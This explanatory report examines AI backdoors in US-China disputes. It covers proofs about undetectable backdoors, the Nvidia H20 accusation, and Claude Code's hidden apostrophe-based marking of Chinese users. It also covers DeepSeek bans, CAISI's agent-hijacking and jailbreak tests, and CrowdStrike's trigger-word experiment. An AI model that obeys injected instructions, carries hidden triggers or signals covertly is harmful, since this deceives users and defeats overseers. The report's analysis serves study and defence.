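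Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper had proposed a simpler defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It works if the noise is much larger than the change the owner makes to the input. But an owner who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and the noise needed to stop that may ruin the model.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A recipient could also use the model and try to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. In their game, an attacker chooses an honest function and then receives a random input to use as the trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer to that input but may change at most a small share, ε, of all its answers. The defender sees either the honest function with a random input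 or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender is nearly always right.

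The winning method resembles distillation. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, learns new functions from small batches of this data, and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the suspicious input. If the majority output differs from the suspect function's, the input is probably a trigger. Rarer backdoors are easier to catch this way because the random batches are less likely to contain altered outputs.

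This general method can take far too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Decision trees, for example, reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at the end of an unusually long series.

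If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation are possible, no fast defence can work for all logical circuits of reasonable size, because an attacker can obfuscate such a circuit so that no fast defence does noticeably better than chance. Large neural networks can simulate these circuits, so no fast defence can work for every network either, although one might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

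The positive results also depend on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could choose the trigger would easily defeat the defender, and a state giving a model to a rival would choose its own. They add that the defender could easily recognise the trigger in their obfuscated circuit with the secret key used to build it. A recipient might likewise learn more from a complete record of how the giver made the model than from the finished weights.

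## Chinese accusations against Nvidia's H20 chips and Anthropic's Claude Code

China's best-known backdoor accusations against American AI companies concern a chip and a program, whereas the proofs about undetectable backdoors concern AI models. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip, but published no evidence that the chip had either. A year later, a Chinese government database warned of a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code did contain the hidden function, which outsiders had found by reading the program.

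### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell to China under American export rules. In April 2025 the US Commerce Department blocked the sales anyway, citing national and economic security. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports that Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on unsold H20 chips in May. The company also said its latest quarterly sales would have been $2.5 billion higher without the export bans.

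The two governments reached a partial truce in London in June. According to Asia Times, China agreed to resume shipments of rare earth minerals, and the United States agreed to allow exports of the H20 and some other products to China. During a visit to Beijing in July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that H20 sales would resume.

Some American politicians thought this was too generous. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) describes protests from senior Democratic senators and the Republican chair of the House China committee, who warned that American chips would train models for China's military. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by saying it would keep China "addicted" to American technology. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent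 also said the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow the growth of Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei. Chinese scepticism about the chip then rose sharply.

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. It said a manufacturer could use a special signal to turn on a camera or microphone, or to make a device collect data and send it back. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. The same week, the White House published an AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern".

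The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July and told it to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of the H20 and submit supporting documents. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a remote way to access or control them.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs estimates that Nvidia risked at most a fine of 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, under the laws the regulator cited. By comparison, Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20 chips, worth about $3.6 billion, from its manufacturer in Taiwan. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. In 2023 the American memory chip maker Micron failed such a review within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. Other Chinese companies became wary of Micron, although the ruling did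 not apply to them.

Nvidia never made the large H20 sales it had expected. For the quarter ending in October 2025, it reported H20 sales of about $50 million, which would be roughly 4,000 chips at the price implied by the order in Taiwan. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. In December 2025, President Trump said the United States would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, which made the H20 less important. Nobody can say how much of the lost business was due to the accusation, because Chinese companies also had to worry that Washington might ban the chip again.

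### What Washington proposed and what Beijing alleged

The regulator based its suspicion partly on American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American AI experts, who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

The first ground was public knowledge. In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced chips to have a way to detect smuggling. The bill had not become law, so it did not require Nvidia to add anything to the H20. The second ground, if true, showed only that Nvidia could build such functions, not that it had.

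An openly required tracking function is not a backdoor, because the buyer knows about it and can decide whether to accept it. But when a foreign government asks for such a function, buyers have some reason to suspect that earlier chips already contain a hidden one.

The bill has since become less specific about how to track chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. An exporter might therefore be able to comply without adding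 anything to the chip. Rehman objects that periodic audits are weak because a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips in time.

American chipmakers have said different things in public and in private about tracking chips. In May 2025 Huang said it was impossible to find AI chips after they were sold. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

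In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the product could prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence supports the Chinese regulator's claim that the technology was mature, or close to it. It does not contradict Nvidia's denial, because a monitoring tool for customers is different from a hidden function for the manufacturer.

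American authorities have also tracked chips without the manufacturer's help. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. These devices are separate from the chips, so a buyer can find them by searching the packaging and the server. The report is evidence that the United States was willing to track shipments covertly, but not that the H20 contained a tracker.

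As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Congress was considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. In July, China had denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time backed tougher chip measures.

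### Locating a chip by signal delay

The strictest option under the bill is a "ping", in which a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is

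speed × round-trip time / 2.

If the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most

200 km × 1 / 2 = 100 km

away. The actual distance is usually shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. A radio link through the air is faster than fibre and would raise the limit to about 150 kilometres.

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Singapore, but a smuggler has moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. If the reply arrives in three milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen or behind a slow connection in Singapore. The smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so the test can confirm only that a chip is close.

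The smuggler could try to extract the secret key and put it in another device near the server. A chip on an isolated network would not answer, which is suspicious but does not reveal its location. Researchers at Georgetown University found in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report, that pings were the most practical method when combined with physical inspections to follow up leads. They expected the cost to be manageable and the system to make smuggling harder, but warned that its weaknesses had received too little attention.

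CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the servers. That might prevent conflicts of interest among American companies, but a Chinese buyer would hardly consider that operator neutral. For an H20 sold legally to China, a ping would confirm that the chip was in China, and measurements from several servers could narrow down its location. A buyer might accept that for a commercial data centre but not for a military one.

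### How a kill switch in a chip could work

A tracking function becomes a kill switch if the chip stops working when it fails a location check. The requirement Rehman quotes covers only the detection of diverted chips, but a Chinese buyer might reasonably worry that a later rule would go further.

A kill switch that needs a command from the manufacturer is of little use against a data centre that blocks outside connections, because the command never reaches the chip. Several readers made this point after the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the Chinese accusation on his blog (*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). One of them, Clive Robinson, described an alternative in which the chip works only while it keeps receiving signed "stay alive" messages. That would disable a chip on an isolated network, but the buyer would easily notice, because the chip would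 stop whenever engineers disconnected it. Another reader suggested that a chip could avoid this by running normally after it lost contact, then quietly failing a few years later. A buyer's acceptance tests would be unlikely to last that long.

A third reader pointed out that anyone who believed the accusation could also grind down a sample of H20 chips layer by layer and compare them with chips known to be clean. This destroys the samples, requires a trustworthy chip or design for comparison, and could miss a function that exists only in the firmware. But engineers design every circuit for a purpose, so if the inspection revealed an unexplained radio receiver or timer, other experts could at least examine it.

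### The evidence against the H20 and China's possible motives

China's regulator published no circuit, firmware or recorded signal from an H20. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted in a comment on Schneier's post, was sceptical because the announcement gave little detail.

Chinese commentators argued mainly that a backdoor was possible, and their arguments would apply equally to a chip without one. The columnist Wang Xinxi, quoted in Asia Times, wrote that Nvidia could hide a backdoor in private areas of its chips that contain encrypted data, and that it might already have added tracking. Another commentator cited a warning by Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, that someone could plant malicious code while a chip is being manufactured, packaged or tested. Other experts noted that Nvidia's ordinary management software can identify chips by their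 serial numbers and might reveal where they are.

The accusation may still have reflected a real security concern, since a Chinese official could think relying on the H20 was dangerous without believing it had a secret radio. The US government had just banned the chip and then allowed it again within four months. Members of Congress and the White House openly wanted to know where such chips were, and Lutnick had described China's dependence on them as a goal.

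The timing of the summons also fits a bargaining tactic. American and Chinese officials had held trade talks in Sweden on 28 and 29 July, and Reuters had reported Nvidia's large order on the 29th. By summoning the company two days later, Beijing showed that it could put those sales at risk, and it could drop the matter if Washington made concessions. However, the evidence for this reading is mostly the timing, which would also be explained by the White House's plan for location checks, published the previous week.

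Another possible motive was to help Chinese chipmakers. Wang wrote that Huawei's Ascend 910B already had more computing power than the H20, but that Chinese companies preferred the H20 for its faster memory and its compatibility with Nvidia's CUDA software. A security warning could give them another reason to switch. The commentator who cited Zhou concluded that companies using Chinese chips would win in the end. The Ministry of State Security had recommended Chinese chips ten days before the summons.

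These motives are compatible, and the poor H20 sales that followed are consistent with all of them. The public record gives China reason to fear what American law might require of future chips, but it does not support the claim that the H20 contained a backdoor. Nvidia could do little beyond denying the claim, since it could not prove with documents that a chip had no hidden function.

### A hidden check in Claude Code

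Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer, where it can read files and execute commands, and it sends requests to an AI model on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, citing national security, but many Chinese programmers reach them using foreign phone numbers and payment cards, private networks or resellers. A reseller typically runs a proxy, a server that forwards customers' requests to Anthropic.

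China's Ministry of State Security and Anthropic both distrusted these proxies, for different reasons. In June 2026 the ministry warned programmers about "relay services" that provide access to foreign models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports the ministry's concern that some operators kept users' data without proper encryption and might leak or sell it. Anthropic objected that Chinese laboratories used proxies to distil Claude into their own models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign that the company attributed to the Chinese developer MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

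At the end of June 2026, outsiders discovered that Claude Code had been secretly checking for such users. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) published the relevant code. The program checked further only if the user had set it to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's own. It then compared that address with a long list of internet domains and with eleven keywords, mostly names connected with Chinese AI developers, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". The list included the domains of Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, those of many resellers, and every address ending in ".cn". The program also checked whether the computer's clock was set to the time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi.

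It recorded the results in a sentence that told the model the date. If the computer was in one of the Chinese time zones, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It recorded the other results by changing the apostrophe in "Today's":

| What the program found in the address | The apostrophe it used |
|---|---|
| No match | An ordinary straight apostrophe |
| A domain on the list | A curly apostrophe |
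| A keyword | A nearly identical character used in phonetic writing |
| Both | A small prime mark |

With four kinds of apostrophe and two date formats, the sentence could carry eight different messages, enough to encode the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Anthropic probably used steganography because a proxy can delete separate identifying data from a request but must forward the text for the customer to get an answer.

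Anthropic also concealed the check by storing the domains and keywords in scrambled form, so a simple search for "deepseek" would not find them. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the check first appeared in version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, and the release notes did not mention it.

The Decoder credits the discovery to a Reddit user called LegitMichel777. KOCPC's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism* reports that the user noticed a remote control feature stopped working when a proxy was on, and found the hidden check while taking the program apart to learn why. Thereallo was examining the program for privacy reasons. Both worked from the finished program without Anthropic's source code, and automatically shortened names made the program harder to read. They could still follow each step, unscramble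 the lists and publish code that others could check against their own copies.

The check was a backdoor in the broad sense, with an address other than Anthropic's as the trigger and the altered punctuation as the payload. But in computer security, the word usually means a secret way to enter or control a system, and the published code gave Anthropic neither access nor control. Thereallo wrote that the function was not malicious but was a strange choice for a tool that requires so much trust.

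The marks also gave Anthropic much less information than users were already sending it. Programmers who used Claude Code sent their questions and parts of their code to the company's servers as they worked. The concealment alarmed people because a company that had secretly added one check to a program with access to users' files could add a more harmful one later.

### Alibaba's ban, the official alert and the fix

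Anthropic confirmed the function almost immediately. On 30 June Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called it an experiment the company had started in March to stop account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team now had better protections, had for some time meant to remove the check, and would do so in the next day's release. Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, cites a Washington Post finding that some resellers charged as little as $12 for subscriptions that can cost $100 a month.

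The explanation is plausible, since the lists contained many resellers as well as AI companies, but it does not explain why Anthropic kept the check secret. Thereallo argued that the company could have documented the check and sent the information openly, and that anyone determined to avoid it could change the time zone or the proxy's name. The check would therefore mostly have caught ordinary programmers with unusual but legitimate set-ups. Anthropic may have expected an announced check to be even easier to avoid.

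Alibaba banned the tool two days after the engineer's statement. *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026), published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, quotes an internal notice that cited "back-door risks" and prohibited its use at work from 10 July. The company had other reasons to act. *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Alibaba told employees to use its own product, Qoder, instead. In June, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of carrying out the largest known distillation attack on its models. According to a source cited by Belanger, Alibaba could also have faced legal risks if Anthropic had caught it breaking the terms of use.

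China's National Vulnerability Database, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology operates, issued the official alert on 8 July. Li and Chen of Reuters reported that it warned that Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send sensitive information, including users' locations and "identity-related identifiers", to remote servers without users' consent. It advised users to uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the backdoor. The database also told organisations to monitor their network traffic for leaks, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

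The alert was right that the program secretly sent information about users, but its wording suggests that the check collected more than it did. For location, the published code sent only whether the computer's time zone was one of two in China, not a precise position. The address test could link a user to a company or reseller but did not identify a person. The same part of the program could also openly include the user's email address in the information for the model, which may be what the alert was referring to.

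Anthropic responded that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code, as Chow (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. This answers the complaint that it had treated customers badly, but not the security concern. The check was on every user's computer, including those of people outside China who used a proxy, although it stayed inactive on most machines.

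By the time of the alert, Anthropic had already released newer versions. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the removal of the tracking code on 1 July. That day's release notes, Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, list dozens of changes but do not mention it. The Chinese database nevertheless treated the problem as fixed in later versions, so users did not have to take Anthropic's word for it or give up the tool permanently. In the same week, two US House committees were investigating American companies that used Chinese models (Constantin, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, 2026).

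### Why nobody could have found this check in a model's weights

The people who found the check in Claude Code could show exactly what triggered it and what it did. The program contained a scrambled list of Chinese companies, so Anthropic could not plausibly have called the check an accident. After Anthropic changed the program, anyone with the same skills could confirm that the check was gone.

Suppose a developer had trained a similar rule into a model's weights, so that the model wrote a slightly different apostrophe whenever a request seemed to come from a Chinese laboratory. Investigators would have no list to unscramble. They would have to guess that punctuation mattered, then collect enough answers under different conditions to notice a pattern. Even then, the developer could call the pattern an accident of training, and nobody could confirm by inspecting the weights that a later version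 lacked the rule.

Readable code is not complete protection either. The check was in a widely used program for almost three months, over a range of 106 version numbers, before anyone publicly reported it, and at least one of the people who found it was looking for something else. The code also could not show what Anthropic did with the marks after they reached its servers, so Thereallo could say only that the company probably processed them there.

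China's regulator had plausible reasons for concern about the H20 but no hidden function to show anyone. A state that suspected a backdoor in the weights of a rival's model would be in much the same position.

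## Western government bans on Chinese-made models

Western governments have directed most of their suspicion of Chinese AI at DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer. It became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned nearly as well as the best American ones. People could download the weights or use DeepSeek's app and website, which sent everything they typed to servers in China. Most of the restrictions that followed within weeks applied to the app and website.

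### The first restrictions on DeepSeek

Italy's ban went furthest because it covered the whole population, while other governments mostly restricted only their own staff and equipment. Italy's data protection authority had asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it trained models on them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

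| Government | Date in 2025 | What it restricted | Whose devices | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | DeepSeek's processing of users' data | Everyone's | No adequate account of how the company handled data |
| Texas | 31 January | DeepSeek and several other Chinese apps | State government's | Data collection by China |
| Taiwan | 31 January | DeepSeek's services | Public bodies' and critical infrastructure operators' | Leaks of data to China |
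| Australia | 4 February | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services | Federal government's | Data collection, and orders a foreign government could give the company |
| South Korea | February | Access to DeepSeek; for about two months, also new downloads of the app | Several ministries' computers; the download halt applied to everyone | Data collection and possible leaks |
| New York | 10 February | The DeepSeek app | State government's | Surveillance and censorship |
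| Virginia | 11 February | All DeepSeek apps | State government's, including equipment that contractors use | Chinese access to data, and security flaws |
| Czech Republic | 9 July | DeepSeek's products | State administration's | Chinese state access to data |

Virginia gave the reasons most closely related to the model itself. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*, the governor cited studies in which DeepSeek sent data unencrypted, failed to block harmful prompts and was vulnerable to jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training). The ban still concerned apps, and the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* also barred anyone from using them over the state's wireless networks. In February 2025, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* reported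 that lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had proposed going beyond DeepSeek to other Chinese models.

The Czech cybersecurity agency distinguished most clearly between DeepSeek's service and its model weights. Its warning did not apply to DeepSeek's open models if an organisation ran them locally, with no contact with DeepSeek's servers. This exemption fits a concern about data, but not one about hidden behaviour in the weights.

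South Korea's halt on DeepSeek downloads ended in April 2025. The country's privacy regulator had found that DeepSeek sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without the users' consent, and DeepSeek said it had stopped. A company can answer a complaint about data by changing where the data go, and a regulator can check the traffic. DeepSeek could not have satisfied a regulator this way if the complaint had been that its weights might contain a backdoor.

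### The Homeland Security order

In the United States, the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department told their staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek. That December, Congress passed a law requiring standards for removing DeepSeek from national security systems run by intelligence agencies or their contractors (reproduced in AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems*). Most civilian agencies still had no common rule.

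The US Department of Homeland Security issued a ban on 24 July 2026 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and published it on 20 October. The law grew out of the department's 2017 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the procedure. An interagency council reviews public and secret information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order under the law in 2025, against Acronis AG, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

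Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products from agency systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems. It also does not apply to private companies or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

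An agency could ask for an exception within 60 days of the order. It had to give a compelling reason, such as the effect on work critical to its mission, and describe any other protection it could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decides on these requests. Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice does not make clear how to count the 60 days. If they began on 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public heard of the order.

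Most of the department's reasons concern data and servers. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government broad power to access private companies' systems. DeepSeek collects personal information when users open an account and may also track their devices. Officials or contractors could send sensitive material to China in their prompts, which could yield useful intelligence. The department also cited research that found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. It encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic and add controls against data leaks until they have removed the products.

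None of that applies to weights on an isolated American server. The department's only statement about the models themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Malware normally means harmful program code, which a careful recipient can keep out of the model's files. "Other security vulnerabilities" could include a backdoor, but also a model being easy for strangers to trick. The department said only that the models may have these problems, which is true of any model whose training the user did not see.

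The ban is broader than most of the reasons for it. A contractor that runs DeepSeek's weights in Virginia and sends no data abroad is still covered. The department may have preferred a simple rule, since checking every contractor's set-up would take far more work than banning DeepSeek by name. Even this rule is hard to apply, because Udinmwen (2026) observes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party products built on DeepSeek are difficult to track. The wording also leaves some cases unclear. In 2025 DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from R1. An agency that uses the Llama version has to work out whether an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers counts as a DeepSeek implementation.

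### The House committees' investigation

A month after Homeland Security published its order, two committees of the House of Representatives issued a 50-page report on Chinese open-weight models in American business. They had opened the investigation in April 2026 and used three companies as examples: the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists their questions, including where the models come from, what data trained them and whether American companies have a good alternative.

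In their fifth and last finding, the one most relevant to backdoors, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner wrote that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the supporting evidence includes independent researchers' finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This description matches an experiment by the American security company CrowdStrike. It illustrates the problem well, because few people testing a coding model would think to mention a sensitive topic such as Tibet.

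The committees also cited an assessment that the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Someone had cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. In South Korea, according to the foreword, an attacker who broke into several large banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These serious dangers come from criminals who deliberately use the models for attacks. A ban on Chinese models in American offices would not stop them, and neither case involves behaviour that the developer hid.

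The other four findings are about markets and policy. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading platform for open models over the previous year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had seen, behind six Chinese ones. The committees argued that Chinese developers owed much of their progress to copying American models through distillation, and that Beijing was using low prices to make foreign companies dependent. They compared this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

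Among the report's twelve recommendations, the committees call for a national programme to build American open-weight models. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with limited waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and other components in a product.

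A bill of materials would help track which models a product is built on. Cursor's own model, Composer 2, was built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an outside developer recognised it. If Cursor's developer, Anysphere, had started from a DeepSeek model instead, a federal office using Composer 2 could have broken the Homeland Security order without knowing. But a bill of materials depends on honest suppliers, and it shows only where a model came from, so a buyer who learns that a product contains Qwen still has to decide whether to trust Qwen.

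### What government testers measured

The US government has both banned and tested Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, to assess rivals' AI systems, including for possible backdoors. CAISI published its first large evaluation that September. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek behind on performance, cost and security.

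The most alarming security result came from a test of agent hijacking. Testers gave each agent an ordinary task, such as dealing with a user's email, and placed an attacker's instructions in the material it would read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model abandoned the user's task and obeyed the attacker 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the American models tested. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

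Others have sometimes misreported this figure. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* presents it as vulnerability to jailbreaking, whereas CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, correctly describes it as a tendency to follow malicious instructions. CAISI tested jailbreaking separately and found that, with a common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

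These are good reasons for a ministry to avoid DeepSeek when choosing an agent to read its mail, but they are poor evidence of a backdoor. An agent that is easy to hijack will follow instructions from anyone who can get text into its input, including China's enemies, whereas someone who planted a secret trigger in a model they shared would want to be the only one able to use it. The more likely explanation is that DeepSeek spent less effort on safety training. A hostile state could still exploit a model this easy to hijack without a backdoor.

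Later evaluations found similar weaknesses in stronger models. CNAS (August 2026) described a test in which one DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. NIST identified the Zhipu model discussed in the House report as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyberattacks.

CAISI also found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. When it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English. The censorship depends on the language of the prompt, as a backdoor depends on its trigger, so a tester who worked only in English would have missed most of it. The developer had an obvious motive, though, since Chinese law requires models offered to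 the public to avoid forbidden political content.

### CrowdStrike's test with politically sensitive words

In November 2025 CrowdStrike published the experiment that comes closest to finding a hidden trigger in a major Chinese model. Its researchers downloaded DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and ran it themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the answers. They wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 sets of added words, some of them politically sensitive in China. For example, a task might be for a system "based in Tibet", though the location made no difference to the code required. They gave the model each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, which produced 30,250 answers.

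Without the added words, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. In a separate trial, the model built a website for a Uyghur community centre that did not check who was logging in, so anyone could have opened the administrator's pages. A similar site for a football fan club had milder flaws.

The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while the Western models that CrowdStrike tested almost always agreed. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in many of these cases it planned the whole program and then refused to write it. Since the researchers ran the weights on their own machines, the refusals must have come from training. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", although DeepSeek could not operate it remotely.

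An ordinary evaluation would very likely miss the change in code quality. A tester needs roughly 400 programs with the suspect phrase and 400 without it to distinguish a 27% rate of flawed programs from a 19% rate by the usual statistical standards. That is practical for one phrase but much harder for thousands, and the tester must first suspect the right one. CrowdStrike had about 250 programs for each set of words, which gives any single rate a margin of error of about five percentage points. With 121 sets, a few will also show high rates by chance. The exact figure for Tibet is therefore less certain than the refusals, which are too frequent to be chance.

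CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had taught R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggested that the insecure code was a side effect of political training. Other researchers had found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. DeepSeek must make its models follow the Chinese government's line, so R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghur" with things it should oppose, and this association may have affected the code it wrote. Alternatively, the web pages R1 learned from may have contained worse code alongside these words.

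The choice of trigger words is also evidence against sabotage of foreign governments. An engineer who wanted to weaken American software would gain little from a trigger that mostly affects Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong members. Someone who wanted to harm those groups would have more reason to choose it, but a rise from 19% to 27% is a crude way to do so, since most of the programs would be unchanged.

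The cause may not matter much to the user, since a Uyghur organisation that installs the website is equally exposed whether or not anyone intended the flaw. But it matters to a government that must judge from the flaw whether DeepSeek acted in good faith. R1's behaviour looks like one of the accidental, or "natural", trojans that IARPA's researchers described.

### The missing proof, and the objections to the bans

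As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a deliberately planted backdoor in a major Chinese model. The House report has a classified annex, and Homeland Security relied partly on evidence it did not publish, so officials may know more than they have said. The public evidence shows weak safeguards, political slant, an insecure app and at least one accidental trigger.

How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly people have looked for backdoors. Anyone can download these models, and many security researchers would like to be known for finding a backdoor in one. But researchers have tested the best published scanners only on models with up to 14 billion weights, and R1 is almost 50 times larger, so a well-hidden backdoor could easily have gone undetected.

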